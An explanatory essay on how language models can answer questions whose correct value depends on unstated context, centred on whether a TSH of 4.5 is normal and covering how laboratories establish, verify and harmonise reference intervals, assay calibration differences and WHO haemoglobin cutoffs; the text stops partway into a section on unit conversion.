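# How language models should answer questions whose correct value depends on unstated context

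## Questions that leave out what their answer depends on

An underspecified question has a clear meaning but leaves out a fact its answer depends on. For example, someone might ask a chatbot, "My TSH is 4.5. Is that normal?" A language model can easily answer yes or no, but either answer could be wrong, because the correct one depends on the laboratory that ran the test, which the person hasn't mentioned. People also leave out such facts when they ask about law, tax and physics.

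The pituitary gland releases thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH), which makes the thyroid produce its own hormones. TSH rises when the thyroid starts to fail and falls when the thyroid is overactive. Because TSH reacts strongly even to small changes in thyroid output, doctors usually measure it first when they suspect a thyroid disorder (Lorde, Elgharably and Kalaria, *Impact of Variation between Assays and Reference Intervals*, 2023). The laboratory reports the result next to a reference interval, which is the range that holds the central 95% of the results that a given method produces in a defined group of healthy people.

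Different methods come with different intervals. An assay is the particular method, instrument and reagents that a laboratory uses to measure a substance, and each manufacturer supplies an interval with its assay. Beyter, Acar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of thyroid hormones reference intervals based on thyroid antibody levels*, list four of them for TSH, here in thousandths of an international unit per litre (mIU/L):

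| Manufacturer | Reference interval for TSH (mIU/L) | Where 4.5 falls |
|---|---|---|
| Roche | 0.27–4.20 | above |
| Siemens | 0.55–4.78 | inside |
| Abbott | 0.35–4.94 | inside |
| Beckman Coulter | 0.38–5.33 | inside |

So 4.5 is slightly high at a hospital that uses Roche's interval and normal at one that uses Abbott's. The two companies together supply about 75% of UK clinical laboratories, according to Kalaria, Sanders and colleagues (2021) in *The diagnosis and management of subclinical hypothyroidism is assay‐dependent*.

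The two companies' reference intervals do not correct for the difference between their assays, so the same person can be high on one and normal on the other. Kalaria's team took samples from 93 primary-care patients whose first test showed subclinical hypothyroidism (a TSH that is raised but below 10 mIU/L, with normal thyroid hormone) and ran each sample on the other company's assay within a day. Roche's TSH results were about 40% higher than Abbott's, and Roche's upper limit is lower, so both differences make a Roche result more likely to be classed as high. Of the 53 patients whose Roche results had shown subclinical hypothyroidism, 40 had normal results on Abbott's assay.

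At that ratio, someone with a 4.5 from Roche would get about 3.2 from Abbott, and someone with a 4.5 from Abbott would get about 6.3 from Roche. Single samples vary a good deal around the average. In paired readings from *The interference of anti-TSH autoantibody on clinical TSH detection*, one patient's TSH was 4.339 on an Abbott platform and 4.620 on a Roche one. The gap is only 6%, but the first result is inside Abbott's interval and the second is above Roche's.

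Even knowing which laboratory ran the test doesn't establish whether the thyroid is healthy. The laboratory's interval shows only whether 4.5 is normal there. The same group's letter to the BMJ, *Different thyroid assays may greatly affect diagnosis and management of hypothyroidism* (2021), said it was uncertain whether Roche's assays lead to wrong diagnoses or Abbott's lead to missed ones.

Sometimes the missing fact makes no difference. A TSH of 2.0 is inside all four intervals and a TSH of 12 is above all of them, so classifying either result doesn't require knowing the manufacturer. The manufacturer matters for results between 0.27 and 0.55 or between 4.20 and 5.33. Almost every question leaves something out, but only material omissions cause trouble. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models answer questions about Indian mutual funds,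 calls an open detail "material" when changing it moves the answer by more than the reporting tolerance.

### Underspecified, ambiguous, unknown or variable

There are four quite different reasons why a model might be unable to give one correct number, and they call for different remedies.

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025), a set of test problems that each lack one fact, includes a simple example of an underspecified question. Janet had some eggs and ate one; how many does she have now? The meaning is clear, and the answer is the starting number minus one, but nobody can work it out without learning the starting number.

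An ambiguous question can mean two or more things. "When was the last time the Giants went to the playoffs?" could be about the football team or the baseball team. Each reading is a complete question with a definite answer, and the asker can resolve the ambiguity by saying which team they meant. Li and her co-authors distinguish ambiguity, which arises when turning the words into a problem, from underspecification, which arises later, when trying to solve that problem.

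In practice, someone who asks about the Giants already knows which team they mean, but someone with a TSH result may never have heard of an assay and may have to find the laboratory report. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, add that the wording of an ambiguous request usually suggests its competing readings, whereas the wording of an underspecified request doesn't indicate what is missing. A reader can see two possible teams in "Giants", but nothing about "4.5" suggests a manufacturer.

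Some questions ask for facts the model doesn't know. "What blood alcohol limit did Singapore's government propose for drivers in July 2026?" is complete and has one answer, 30 milligrams per 100 millilitres, as Sun reported in *Lower alcohol limits, jail for first-time drink-driving offenders proposed* (2026). A model whose training data ended before that month can't recall it. The model can find the answer with a web search, but not by asking the user, who presumably doesn't know it either.

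Finally, some questions have no single correct value because the quantity itself varies. "What TSH do healthy adults have on the Abbott assay?" omits nothing important, and the model may know all there is to know, but healthy adults differ from one another. The correct answer is a spread of values, and 0.35–4.94 is a fair summary of it. More facts about one particular adult might narrow the spread for that adult, but the original question would still have no single answer.

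Real questions mix these conditions. The main defect of the TSH question is that it doesn't name the laboratory, but "normal" is also a little ambiguous, since the person may really want to know whether they need treatment. That depends on a decision limit, a threshold for diagnosis or treatment based on outcomes or expert agreement rather than the spread among healthy people. Lorde and his co-authors report that guidelines recommend levothyroxine, a replacement thyroid hormone, once TSH reaches 10 mIU/L, or at lower values if the patient has symptoms. If the question is about treatment, the assay hardly matters at 4.5, and it is more useful to find out whether the person feels unwell. Even when given the laboratory's name, a model may still lack the interval that laboratory prints.

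Researchers use "underspecified" and "ambiguous" in different ways. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, call a question underspecified if interpreting it requires more context. This includes "what's the capital?", which lacks a country, but also the question about the Giants and a request for the "best" smartwatches. *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025) classifies "Who was the president in 1989?" as ambiguous, although it lacks only a country. I would not put much weight on borderline cases like that one.

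Estimates of how common the problem is depend on how it is defined. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle ran an automatic classifier over four standard collections of factual questions and found that the underspecified share ranged from about 16% in TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, to 53% in FRAMES, a set of multi-step ones. These figures include ambiguous questions, and they are rough because the classifier agreed with expert labels only 77% of the time. Still, many of the questions seem to leave unclear which answer is meant, even though researchers mark models' replies to them against answers fixed in advance.

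### The same gap outside medicine

The answer to "What's the legal alcohol limit for driving?" depends on the place, the driver and the date. In most US states the limit is 0.08% for drivers aged 21 or over and between 0.00% and 0.02% for younger drivers, depending on the state. When Singapore's lower limit was proposed in July 2026, the existing limit was 80 milligrams per 100 millilitres of blood, which is equivalent to 0.08%. The proposal would reduce it to 30 milligrams, so driving at 50 would become illegal. The answer also depends on whether alcohol is measured in blood or breath. Singapore's separate breath limit was 35 micrograms at the time of the proposal and would fall to 15 under it, so "35" and "80" can both be correct answers for Singapore.

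Questions about tax thresholds have much the same problem, and the study of Indian mutual funds includes an example. An investor who lives in India sells units in a share fund at a long-term gain of 266,118 rupees. The first 125,000 rupees of such gains each year are tax-free, and the rest is taxed at 12.5% plus a small levy. But the exemption covers all such gains together, and this investor has already made 60,000 rupees on other shares that year, which the question doesn't mention. The tax is therefore 26,145 rupees. It would be 18,345 rupees if the earlier gains were left out, and 23,516 rupees if they were counted under the rule in force until July 2024, which had a lower rate and a lower exemption.

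Each of the two wrong figures follows from a real rule, though one of the rules is out of date, and the arithmetic is correct. Yadav and colleagues call this error "frame collapse", in which the model commits to one interpretation of an underspecified question without establishing that it is the right one or telling the user. The error is hard to catch because a checker who compares the answer with the data behind it will find that they agree.

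The question "What is the boiling point of water?" is also strictly underspecified, because water boils at 100 °C at sea level and at about 93 °C at an altitude of 2,000 metres. This is a milder case because nearly everyone who asks has sea-level pressure in mind, or would accept it, so "100 °C" serves them well. The TSH question has no default that is as widely shared, and the person asking has no reason to suspect that it needs one.

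### Five possible replies

A model that receives the TSH question can respond in five ways that are open about the gap.

| Response | Sample reply to "My TSH is 4.5. Is that normal?" |
|---|---|
| Stated assumption | "I'll assume your laboratory uses a Roche assay, with an upper limit of about 4.2 mIU/L. On that basis 4.5 is slightly high." |
| Conditional answer | "If your laboratory uses a Roche assay (upper limit about 4.2), 4.5 is slightly high. If it uses an Abbott assay (upper limit about 4.9), 4.5 is within the normal range." |
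| Range | "The upper limit for TSH is usually somewhere between 4.2 and 5.3 mIU/L, so 4.5 is close to the borderline." |
| Clarifying question | "What normal range does your laboratory report show next to the result?" |
| Refusal | "I can't say whether that result is normal. Please ask the doctor who ordered the test." |

The answer that states its assumption differs from frame collapse by only a few words. Without its first sentence and the opening of its second, it would read "4.5 is slightly high", which is exactly what a model would write if it had never noticed that anything was missing. A user who saw only that shorter answer couldn't tell whether the model had noticed.

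A reader could also easily misread the range in the third reply, because "between 4.2 and 5.3" and "0.35 to 4.94" both look like a normal range for TSH. The first describes how the upper limit varies between manufacturers, and it narrows to one number once the user gives the interval on the report. The second describes how healthy people differ on one assay, so naming the laboratory does not narrow it.

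The clarifying question in the sample is about the printed interval, not the manufacturer. A patient can read the interval off the page, and it is enough to tell whether 4.5 falls inside it, whoever made the machine. Patients often wouldn't know which assay was used.

Models can combine these responses. A reply might give the conditional answer and then ask for the printed interval, or state an assumption and invite a correction. The mutual fund study proposes an order of preference for financial assistants. They should first use whatever the user's circumstances already settle. If that isn't enough, they should state the basis of the answer and name the alternatives that matter. They should ask only when there is no basis for an answer, and decline when the data cannot supply one.

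## How laboratories set a reference interval

A laboratory can set the reference interval for TSH by measuring a group of healthy people and calculating the interval itself, or by taking an interval from a manufacturer, a publication or a national list and checking that it suits the local patients. Most laboratories use an existing interval because recruiting and testing enough healthy people is slow and expensive.

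*Defining, Establishing, and Verifying Reference Intervals in the Clinical Laboratory* (EP28-A3c, 2010) gives the most widely used instructions for both routes. This guideline comes from the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI), a non-profit membership organisation that writes standards for laboratories. According to the guideline, few laboratories, or even manufacturers, carry out the full study it recommends. Many test far fewer people, and for some common tests they still rely on decades-old work done with other methods on other populations.

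### Choosing the healthy people

A laboratory that does carry out the study must first decide who counts as healthy. Health has no universal definition, so CLSI asks each laboratory to write down its own criteria. Volunteers fill in a questionnaire about illness, medicines, smoking, alcohol and pregnancy, and the laboratory leaves out anyone who fails the criteria. The guideline suggests possible reasons for exclusion, including obesity, prescription drugs, recent blood donation and occupation, but none is compulsory. Two careful laboratories can therefore exclude different people and arrive at different intervals.

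CLSI suggests that volunteers closer in age to the patients are often more useful, and it rejects young, healthy adults as the proper standard for everyone. Staff should take and handle the blood exactly as they would for patients, since food, posture, exercise and the time of day shift some results. The finished interval reflects differences between people, changes within each person and the instrument's measurement error.

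Some tests need separate intervals for men and women, or for different ages. Each group needs at least 120 people, so a laboratory that splits by sex and into three age bands needs at least 720. A characteristic used to exclude people from one study can be used to define separate groups in another. For example, a general laboratory might leave pregnant women out, while one that serves an obstetrics practice might set an interval for each trimester.

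CLSI describes two rules for when to split a reference interval, and they can give different results. Harris and Boyd compare the gap between the two groups' averages with its sampling error. For two equally large groups with the same spread, their threshold is a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations. Sinton and colleagues require a gap of at least a quarter of the width of the combined reference interval, which is about 1.1 standard deviations if the results follow a bell curve. If the averages for men and women differ by 0.7 standard deviations, a laboratory would print two intervals under Harris and Boyd's rule but only one under Sinton's.

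### From 120 results to two limits

The laboratory sorts the 120 results from lowest to highest and finds the values that cut off 2.5% at each end. The lower reference limit has rank 0.025 × (120 + 1) = 3.025, so it is the third-lowest result. The upper limit has rank 0.975 × 121 = 117.975, so it is the 118th.

This method uses only the order of the results and assumes nothing about the shape of their distribution. That suits TSH, because a few healthy people have values far above the rest and a bell curve would fit the results badly. The size of the highest result also doesn't affect the upper limit, which is the 118th value whether the highest TSH in the group is 9 or 90.

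Before ranking the results, the laboratory checks for outliers. CLSI supports a simple test that discards the most extreme result if the gap between it and its neighbour is at least a third of the whole range. If a group's TSH results run from 0.3 to 9.0 and the second-highest is 5.8, the gap is 3.2 and the range is 8.7, so the laboratory would drop the 9.0 and recruit a replacement. If the second-highest were 6.5, the 9.0 would stay. CLSI prefers to keep a result unless it is known to come from a mistake.

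The drawback of ranking is that each limit depends on a handful of people near the end of the line. Another 120 volunteers would supply a different third-lowest value. Simple probability shows how different it could be. On average, three people in 120 have results below the true 2.5th percentile, but the number varies from sample to sample:

- There is a 4.8% chance that nobody does, in which case even the lowest result is above the true limit.
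- There is a 3.2% chance that seven or more do, in which case the seventh-lowest result is still below the true limit.

In the other 92% of samples, the true lower limit lies between the lowest and the seventh-lowest result. That range is the limit's 90% confidence interval. It covers slightly more than 90% because ranks are whole numbers, and stopping at the sixth-lowest result would cover only 87%. By symmetry, the confidence interval for the upper limit runs from the 114th result to the 120th.

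The same arithmetic explains the number 120. The chance that nobody in the group falls below the true lower limit is 0.975 multiplied by itself once per person, and the method needs enough people to bring that chance down to 5% or less. That takes 119 people for 90% confidence. It takes 146 for 95% confidence and 210 for 99%, the figures that CLSI gives. A minimum of 39 people would yield two limits, but these would be the lowest and highest results in the group, so one unusual volunteer could set either.

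Even with 120 people, the upper limit for a test with a long tail depends a lot on who happens to be recruited. Suppose that TSH in healthy people follows a log-normal curve (the logarithms of the results form a bell curve) and that Abbott's interval of 0.35–4.94 is exactly right for them. If many laboratories each tested 120 people from this population, using the same assay and instructions, 90% of the laboratories would get an upper limit between about 4.0 and 6.9. Roughly one in five would get a limit below 4.5 and would mark the TSH in the running example as high.

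That spread is more than half the width of the interval. CLSI cites advice to keep the uncertainty in a limit below a fifth of the interval's width, and a proposal to test up to 700 people when results are highly skewed. With 700 people, the upper limit in this example would usually fall between about 4.4 and 5.5, which is better but still imprecise. These figures depend on the assumed curve, and a manufacturer may well have tested more than 120 people.

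According to *Decision Rules for Measurement Results in Testing and Medical Laboratories* (2026), a review of how laboratories interpret results, CLSI has replaced EP28-A3c with two guidelines, EP44 for establishing intervals and EP45 for verifying them. The new guidelines describe a study of 120 people as small and recommend several hundred, but allow 60 or 80 if necessary for groups such as children.

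### Healthy people outside the interval

By definition, even a perfectly estimated reference interval leaves out 5% of healthy people. For TSH, one healthy person in 40 is above the upper limit and one in 40 is below the lower limit.

Doctors often order many tests at once, which raises the chance that a healthy person has a result outside its reference interval. If 20 tests are independent, the chance that a healthy person is inside all 20 intervals is 0.95 to the 20th power, or about 36%. The other 64% have at least one result outside. With ten tests, about 40% do. Real tests are not fully independent, since several measure related features of the liver or the red blood cells, so the true share is usually lower. It is still high enough that one slightly abnormal result on a long report is weak evidence of disease.

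A result inside the interval does not prove that someone is healthy either. The study included no one with thyroid disease, so it does not show how many people with the disease would have a TSH below the upper limit. That requires a study of patients, which is the kind of evidence used to set a decision limit. For cholesterol and glycated haemoglobin, a measure of long-term blood sugar, CLSI notes that agreed decision limits have replaced reference intervals altogether.

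### Borrowing an interval

In a short guide to EP28-A3c, CLSI describes the usual way for a laboratory to check that somebody else's interval fits. The laboratory confirms that the original study tested at least 120 people, and that its method, population and sample handling were comparable to the laboratory's own. It then tests 20 healthy people itself and may use the interval if no more than two results fall outside it. Otherwise the interval fails, although EP28-A3c also allows the laboratory to test a second group of 20 when three or four results fall outside.

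The check is cheap, but it isn't strong. The number of people outside follows the binomial distribution, so the chance of passing is easy to work out:

| Share of local healthy people who are outside the interval | Chance of passing with one group of 20 | Chance of passing with a second try |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% (far too wide) | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 5% (correct) | 92% | 99% |
| 10% | 68% | 87% |
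| 20% | 21% | 29% |

An interval that flags twice as many healthy people as it should will pass about two times in three, or nearly nine times in ten if the laboratory uses its second try. An interval that is much too wide passes almost every time, since hardly anyone falls outside it. People with a real abnormality will then get results marked as normal.

The check also doesn't distinguish results above the interval from results below it. In the log-normal example, Abbott's interval is exactly right for the local population. If the laboratory printed Roche's interval of 0.27–4.20 by mistake, about 5.2% of healthy people would fall outside it, compared with 5% for Abbott's, so both intervals would pass about 92% of the time. But the share of healthy people whose TSH the laboratory reported as high would rise from 2.5% to 4.3%, and a TSH of 4.5 would count as high.

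When the check fails, the mismatch can be large. Friščić, Perkov and colleagues (2024), in *CLSI-based verification and de novo establishment of reference intervals*, checked Canadian intervals for 19 blood tests on newborns at a hospital in Zagreb. Fourteen intervals passed with the first 20 babies and two more with the second 20. The other three failed twice, so the hospital set its own intervals from about 120 babies for each test. The worst case was direct bilirubin, a breakdown product of old red blood cells that the liver has processed. The Canadian interval was 3–8 micromoles per litre, and only four babies in each group of 20 had results inside it. The hospital's own interval was 6–17, so a result of 12 is well above the Canadian interval but normal by the hospital's.

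It is hard to say which of the two better describes healthy newborns. The Canadian researchers recruited healthy children, whereas the Zagreb team, for ethical reasons, used blood left over from tests that doctors had already ordered because of problems such as jaundice or fever. The team excluded babies with abnormal total bilirubin or signs of inflammation, but the rest were still not a random sample of healthy newborns.

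### Using patients' results instead

Indirect methods estimate a reference interval from the thousands of ordinary patients' results that laboratories already hold, without recruiting anyone. Most of those results are normal, so the main hump in their distribution is assumed to represent people without the relevant disease. Statistical software finds this hump and calculates its central 95%. Laboratories did this on graph paper in the 1960s, and newer programs fit the curve automatically.

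Choosing which results to include helps keep sick people out of the hump. In *Indirect methods for reference interval determination*, Jones, Haeckel and colleagues (2018) recommend using outpatients rather than inpatients. They also recommend only one result per person, because doctors retest people who are ill and their results would otherwise count several times. A laboratory can also use related tests to exclude people. For example, if it is studying thyroxine, the main thyroid hormone, it might drop anyone whose TSH is abnormal. Jones and colleagues consider 1,000 people a small number for an indirect method and 10,000 a large one.

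Experts disagreed about these methods for years. In EP28-A3c, CLSI called the resulting intervals rough estimates at best, since nobody has checked that the people in the data are healthy. Jones and colleagues, writing for a committee of the International Federation of Clinical Chemistry (IFCC), answered that direct studies have problems too. Their volunteers are few and rarely chosen at random, and some have undetected diseases. Patient data are cheap and plentiful, and they are produced with the same tubes, machines and routines as the results that doctors need to interpret. Comparing a patient with other people who visit doctors also has some merit. By 2026 CLSI had partly changed its position, and according to *Decision Rules for Measurement Results in Testing and Medical Laboratories* its new guideline accepts indirect methods for verifying an interval.

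The committee's argument is persuasive for tests on which sick and healthy people differ clearly. TSH is a harder case because mild thyroid failure raises it only a little. The results of people with early disease therefore overlap with the upper tail of healthy results, where the upper limit has to be set.

VeRUS (verification of reference intervals based on the uncertainty of sampling), a method from 2025, combines patient data with the older 120-person standard. The software estimates a local interval from routine results, then puts a margin around each limit of both the local interval and the borrowed one. Each margin is as wide as the uncertainty that a study of 120 people would leave. If the margins overlap at both the lower and upper limits, the borrowed interval passes.

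In simulations of nine common blood tests, VeRUS accepted correct intervals 98% of the time on average, about as often as the 20-person check with its second try. It was much better at rejecting wrong ones. It accepted 4% of intervals that were far too wide, while the 20-person check accepted all of them. When intervals left out 20% of healthy people, VeRUS accepted 7% of them and the 20-person check accepted 29%. The simulated data were fairly clean, with at least 1,000 results in each set and no more than a fifth of them from sick people, so a hospital with messier records should expect somewhat worse results. Roche Diagnostics, which employs most of the method's developers, paid for the work.

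VeRUS also allows a margin as wide as the uncertainty from a sample of 120 people. For TSH, that margin is very wide at the upper end, so two intervals can easily count as equivalent even if one has an upper limit below 4.5 and the other has one above it.

### Croatia's national intervals after twenty years

Some countries have tried to spare laboratories this work by agreeing on common, or harmonised, intervals. Croatia published such a set in 2004, based on people from Zagreb and the surrounding area. Methods, diets and the population have since changed, and *Verification of harmonized reference intervals in Croatia* (Friščić, Burazer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the intervals still fit.

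The team recruited 136 apparently healthy adults, many of them hospital staff, between July 2024 and June 2025. After questionnaires and blood tests for inflammation, 100 remained, 40 men and 60 women. The team applied the 20-person check to each interval, using a second group of 20 if the first failed. All the intervals for blood cells and clotting passed, as did those for 25 of 27 chemical tests.

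The exceptions were total calcium and alkaline phosphatase, an enzyme found mainly in liver and bone. For calcium, 15 of the first 20 results and 16 of the second 20 were inside the interval, and all the others were above it. For alkaline phosphatase, 10 of the first 20 women under 50 and 11 of the second 20 were inside the interval, as were 15 of the first 20 men and 13 of the second 20. All the others were below it.

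The team replaced the failed intervals with international ones, which passed. For men, the interval for alkaline phosphatase changed from 60–142 units per litre to 43–115, so a result of 50 went from low to normal and a result of 130 from normal to high. For calcium, the team tried a British interval of 2.20–2.60 millimoles per litre and the manufacturer's 2.20–2.65. Both passed on the same blood samples, so the team could not use the check to decide between them. They preferred the British interval because its origins are better documented.

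Three of the passes look doubtful. For men's haemoglobin, the published table gives a lower limit of 138 grams per litre and a lower quartile of 128, so about five of the 20 men must have been below the limit. Yet the same row lists all 20 as inside the interval. The men's red cell count and haematocrit (the share of blood made up of red cells) have the same contradiction. Either the quartiles or the tallies of men inside the interval are wrong. If the tallies are wrong, these three intervals should have failed.

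Apart from those three, the team tested 68 intervals, and for 51 of them all 20 people's results fell inside. If each interval left out 5% of local healthy people, that should happen for only about 24. Strict screening probably accounts for some of the difference. For example, the researchers had excluded anyone with a C-reactive protein (a marker of inflammation) above 5, so the remaining people were almost certain to fall inside its interval of "below 5". But some of the intervals are probably wider than they need to be, and the 20-person check can't detect that. The data support the claim that most of the national intervals don't flag too many healthy adults at the hospital, which is weaker than Friščić and colleagues' conclusion that most of them remain suitable there.

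### What laboratories have to do and to report

Accreditation bodies assess medical laboratories against ISO 15189, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization. The current edition (ISO, 2022) requires a laboratory to define reference intervals and decision limits that reflect the patients it serves, record their basis, and tell users about them. The laboratory must review them periodically and whenever it changes a method. It may use the manufacturer's interval if it has verified that the people whose results the interval is based on are a suitable comparison for its own patients. If it runs the same test on different machines or at different sites, it must compare their results and act on any difference that affects the intervals.

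The standard's clause on reference intervals does not specify a number of people, a statistical test or a fixed schedule for reviews. Two accredited laboratories can therefore both comply and still print different intervals for the same test.

Laboratories have these duties because a reference limit is an estimate of one percentile, in one population, measured by one method. A new assay or a different group of patients changes the value of that percentile, and making the old estimate more precise doesn't correct for the change. When a language model gives "the" upper limit for TSH, it is repeating one such estimate.

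ISO requires reports to identify the laboratory and to include units where appropriate, the method where relevant and the reference interval as necessary. A laboratory can leave something out if it has documented a reason. It can also agree with its users to send simplified results, as long as the omitted information is readily available. Someone may therefore see only "TSH 4.5" on a phone, without the reference interval.

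## What makes reference intervals differ: assay, population and units

Some of the difference between printed reference intervals is due to who happened to volunteer, and the rest is due to assays, populations and units. The importance of these three factors varies greatly from test to test. The same reference values work almost everywhere for some analytes (the substances or properties that laboratory tests measure), while results for others are very hard to interpret without knowing who made the assay.

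### Assays and calibration

An analyser measures a substance indirectly. It compares a signal, such as the light given off when antibodies attach to the substance, with the signal from a calibrator, a sample to which the manufacturer has assigned a value. If two manufacturers assign values differently, their machines give different numbers for the same blood, and each needs its own reference interval.

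To make their assays agree, manufacturers rely on a chain of comparisons. Each manufacturer uses a certified reference material to assign a value to its internal calibrator, then uses that calibrator to assign values to the ones it sells. As *Recommendations for assessing commutability of a replacement batch* explains, the reference material must also be commutable, meaning it behaves on each assay as patients' samples do. Otherwise two assays could agree on the material and still disagree on patients' samples.

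Glycated haemoglobin (HbA1c), the share of haemoglobin with glucose attached, shows how well this can work. Sweden, Japan and the United States each chose a method arbitrarily, and the three gave different results, according to NGSP, the American programme that certifies HbA1c methods. The IFCC then developed a more specific reference method and approved it in 2001. The national results differed from the new ones in a regular way, so a straight line converts between them:

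HbA1c in % = 0.0915 × HbA1c in mmol/mol + 2.15

An IFCC HbA1c result of 48 mmol/mol equals 6.5% on the American scale. NGSP now certifies about 400 methods. In May 2024, the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean) among 24 of its top-level laboratories was 1.67%. For a sample with a true value of 6.5%, nearly all of them would report between 6.3% and 6.7%.

CA 19-9, a molecule that rises in pancreatic and some other cancers, is at the opposite extreme. Kremser, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal evaluation of external quality assessment results for CA 15-3, CA 19-9*, analysed 14 surveys in which about 244 laboratories measured the same samples. Abbott's results were typically about six and a half times as high as Roche's (549% higher). Laboratories using the same manufacturer's assay mostly agreed to within a CV of 10%, so the assays were precise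 but on different scales. Yet most manufacturers use a cut-off of about 37 thousand units per litre (kU/L). At the typical ratio between the two assays, a sample that reads 30 kU/L on Roche's, below the cut-off, would read about 195 kU/L on Abbott's.

The gap is probably smaller for real patients, because the survey samples were pooled serum with added material from tumour cell lines, which may not behave in the assays as patient samples do. *Comparative Analytical Performance and Clinical Agreement of Chemiluminescence Microparticle Immunoassay*, a 2026 study in Thailand, compared the techniques that Abbott and Roche use and found that Abbott's gave only modestly higher results in healthy people, though the two still needed different upper limits.

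The tumour markers CA 19-9, CA 15-3 and CA 125 have no international reference material. For CA 15-3 and CA 125, the highest and lowest manufacturers' values differed about twofold. Kremser and colleagues found better agreement for alpha-fetoprotein and carcinoembryonic antigen, which do have international reference materials.

How closely assays agree can depend heavily on the calibrator. *Assessment of WHO 07/202 reference material and human serum pools for commutability* reports an initial variability of 208% among six assays for soluble transferrin receptor, a marker of iron status. Recalibrating the assays with an international reference material cut the variability to 55.7%. Mathematical recalibration with pooled human serum cut it to 13.8% or 4.6%, depending on how the researchers prepared the pools.

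Assays can give different results even when they are calibrated to a common standard. Ferritin, a protein that stores iron, has traceable standards, but a study that Timbrell describes in *The Role and Limitations of the Reference Interval Within Clinical Chemistry* (2024) found that Beckman's and Roche's results differed by 31% to 57% at the levels where doctors make decisions. Some methods of measuring creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys clear, also react to other substances in the blood. *Clinical evaluation of analytical variations in serum creatinine measurements* (2012) points out that a better calibrator can't correct for this.

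Creatinine results from different laboratories now agree more closely than they used to. *Bias-corrected serum creatinine from UK Biobank electronic medical records* compares results from ordinary medical records with results from a central laboratory for 70,231 people who had both in the same year. The medical records had higher medians in the early years. Manufacturers began to improve their standardisation in 2009, and by 2013 the medians were nearly identical. A creatinine reference interval from an old textbook may therefore be wrong today even if the population hasn't changed.

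How staff draw blood can also shift an interval. Dustin Bunch, writing for ADLM, an American association for laboratory medicine, describes how one laboratory set its interval for chromium. Staff filled each volunteer's chromium tube last, after six others, by which time the blood had washed loose chromium out of the steel needle. Patients tested only for chromium gave a single tube, so their results were higher than the interval allowed for.

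### Haemoglobin and the patient

Measurements of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells, depend much less on the analyser. In its *Guideline on haemoglobin cutoffs to define anaemia in individuals and populations* (2024), the World Health Organization (WHO) expects all accredited, well-maintained instruments to give acceptably similar results. Who the patient is and where they live matter more.

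WHO defines anaemia as a haemoglobin below 105 grams per litre (g/L) at 6–23 months of age, 110 at 24–59 months, 115 at 5–11 years and 120 at 12–14 years. For adults up to 65 the cutoff is 120 for women who aren't pregnant and 130 for men. In pregnancy it is 110 in the first and third trimesters and 105 in the second. As Timbrell explains, pregnant women retain water, which dilutes their blood.

People who live at high altitude and people who smoke have more haemoglobin, so WHO subtracts an amount from their results before comparing them with the cutoff. The deduction for altitude is zero below 500 metres, 14 g/L at 2,000–2,499 metres and 33 g/L at 4,500–4,999 metres. The deduction for smoking ranges from 3 to 6 g/L, depending on the number of cigarettes.

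Applying these rules to a single result of 122 g/L gives very different answers:

| Person with a haemoglobin of 122 g/L | Result after deductions | Cutoff | WHO classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, not pregnant, at sea level | 122 | 120 | no anaemia |
| Man at sea level | 122 | 130 | mild anaemia |
| Woman, not pregnant, at sea level, 15 cigarettes a day | 117 | 120 | mild anaemia |
| Woman, not pregnant, in Mexico City (about 2,240 metres) | 108 | 120 | moderate anaemia |
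| Woman in her second trimester in Mexico City | 108 | 105 | no anaemia |

A patient's sex may not be enough to determine which interval applies. Timbrell notes that hormone therapy moves many of transgender patients' blood results close to the intervals for their affirmed gender, so a doctor may also need to know about the treatment.

Doctors use WHO's haemoglobin cutoffs to diagnose anaemia, as they would a decision limit, but WHO calculated them from the spread among healthy people because it lacked enough evidence about symptoms and outcomes. It chose the 5th percentile, whereas a reference interval starts at the 2.5th. If a laboratory drew its lower reference limit from the same healthy people, the limit would be lower than WHO's cutoff, and a result between the two would be normal on the laboratory's report but count as anaemia under WHO's cutoff.

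Reference values also change over time. McHugh, Tandiono and colleagues (2026) report in *Implications of changes in WHO haemoglobin elevation adjustment* that WHO's previous altitude adjustment, from 2001, was based on small, unrepresentative samples. For men, newer data suggested a haemoglobin cutoff of about 135 g/L, but WHO kept 130, partly because it worried that a higher cutoff might lead to unnecessary iron treatment.

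### Which facts should change the comparison

Some factors that change a result should not change the reference interval. WHO adjusts for altitude but not for infection or inflammation, even though both can lower haemoglobin. Infection lowers it by causing anaemia, so adjusting for infection would hide the condition the test is meant to find.

There is a mathematical reason to treat the two differently. Alpay, Higgins and Desai, in *Some statistical theory for interpreting reference distributions* (2024), consider a feature *x*, such as exercise habits, that affects a test result *y* but is equally common among healthy and unhealthy people. The probability that someone is healthy (*H*) is then:

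P(H | y, x) = p(y | x, H) × P(H) / p(y | x)

The first term on the right is the distribution of results among healthy people who share the feature. This is the right comparison for an athlete, because creatine kinase, a muscle enzyme, rises after hard exercise and might look alarming next to an interval based on inactive people. Infection doesn't meet the condition because it is more common among people who are ill. A reference interval alone can't give the probability of disease, because the equation also requires P(H), the share of people who are healthy, and p(y | x), which includes the results of sick people.

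Adjusting for ethnicity is more contentious. WHO cites a report that average haemoglobin is 10 g/L lower in Black people than in White people. It doesn't adjust for this because it considers the evidence insufficient, and because mixed ancestry would make any adjustment hard to apply. Such adjustments can also mislead. Doctors used to apply a race correction when estimating kidney function from creatinine, but it overestimated function in some populations and could hide chronic kidney disease. New guidelines dropped it in 2021.

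A child's results change gradually with age, but printed intervals jump at certain birthdays. If one interval covers ages 8–9 and the next covers 10–11, the same result can go from normal to abnormal on the child's tenth birthday. Bunch describes continuous intervals, which use an equation to calculate limits for the child's exact age. The main obstacle to using them is that hospital software accepts only fixed limits.

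### Converting units and guessing them

American laboratories usually report glucose and creatinine as a mass, in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Many other countries use SI units, which count molecules in moles. The conversion depends on how much a mole of the substance weighs.

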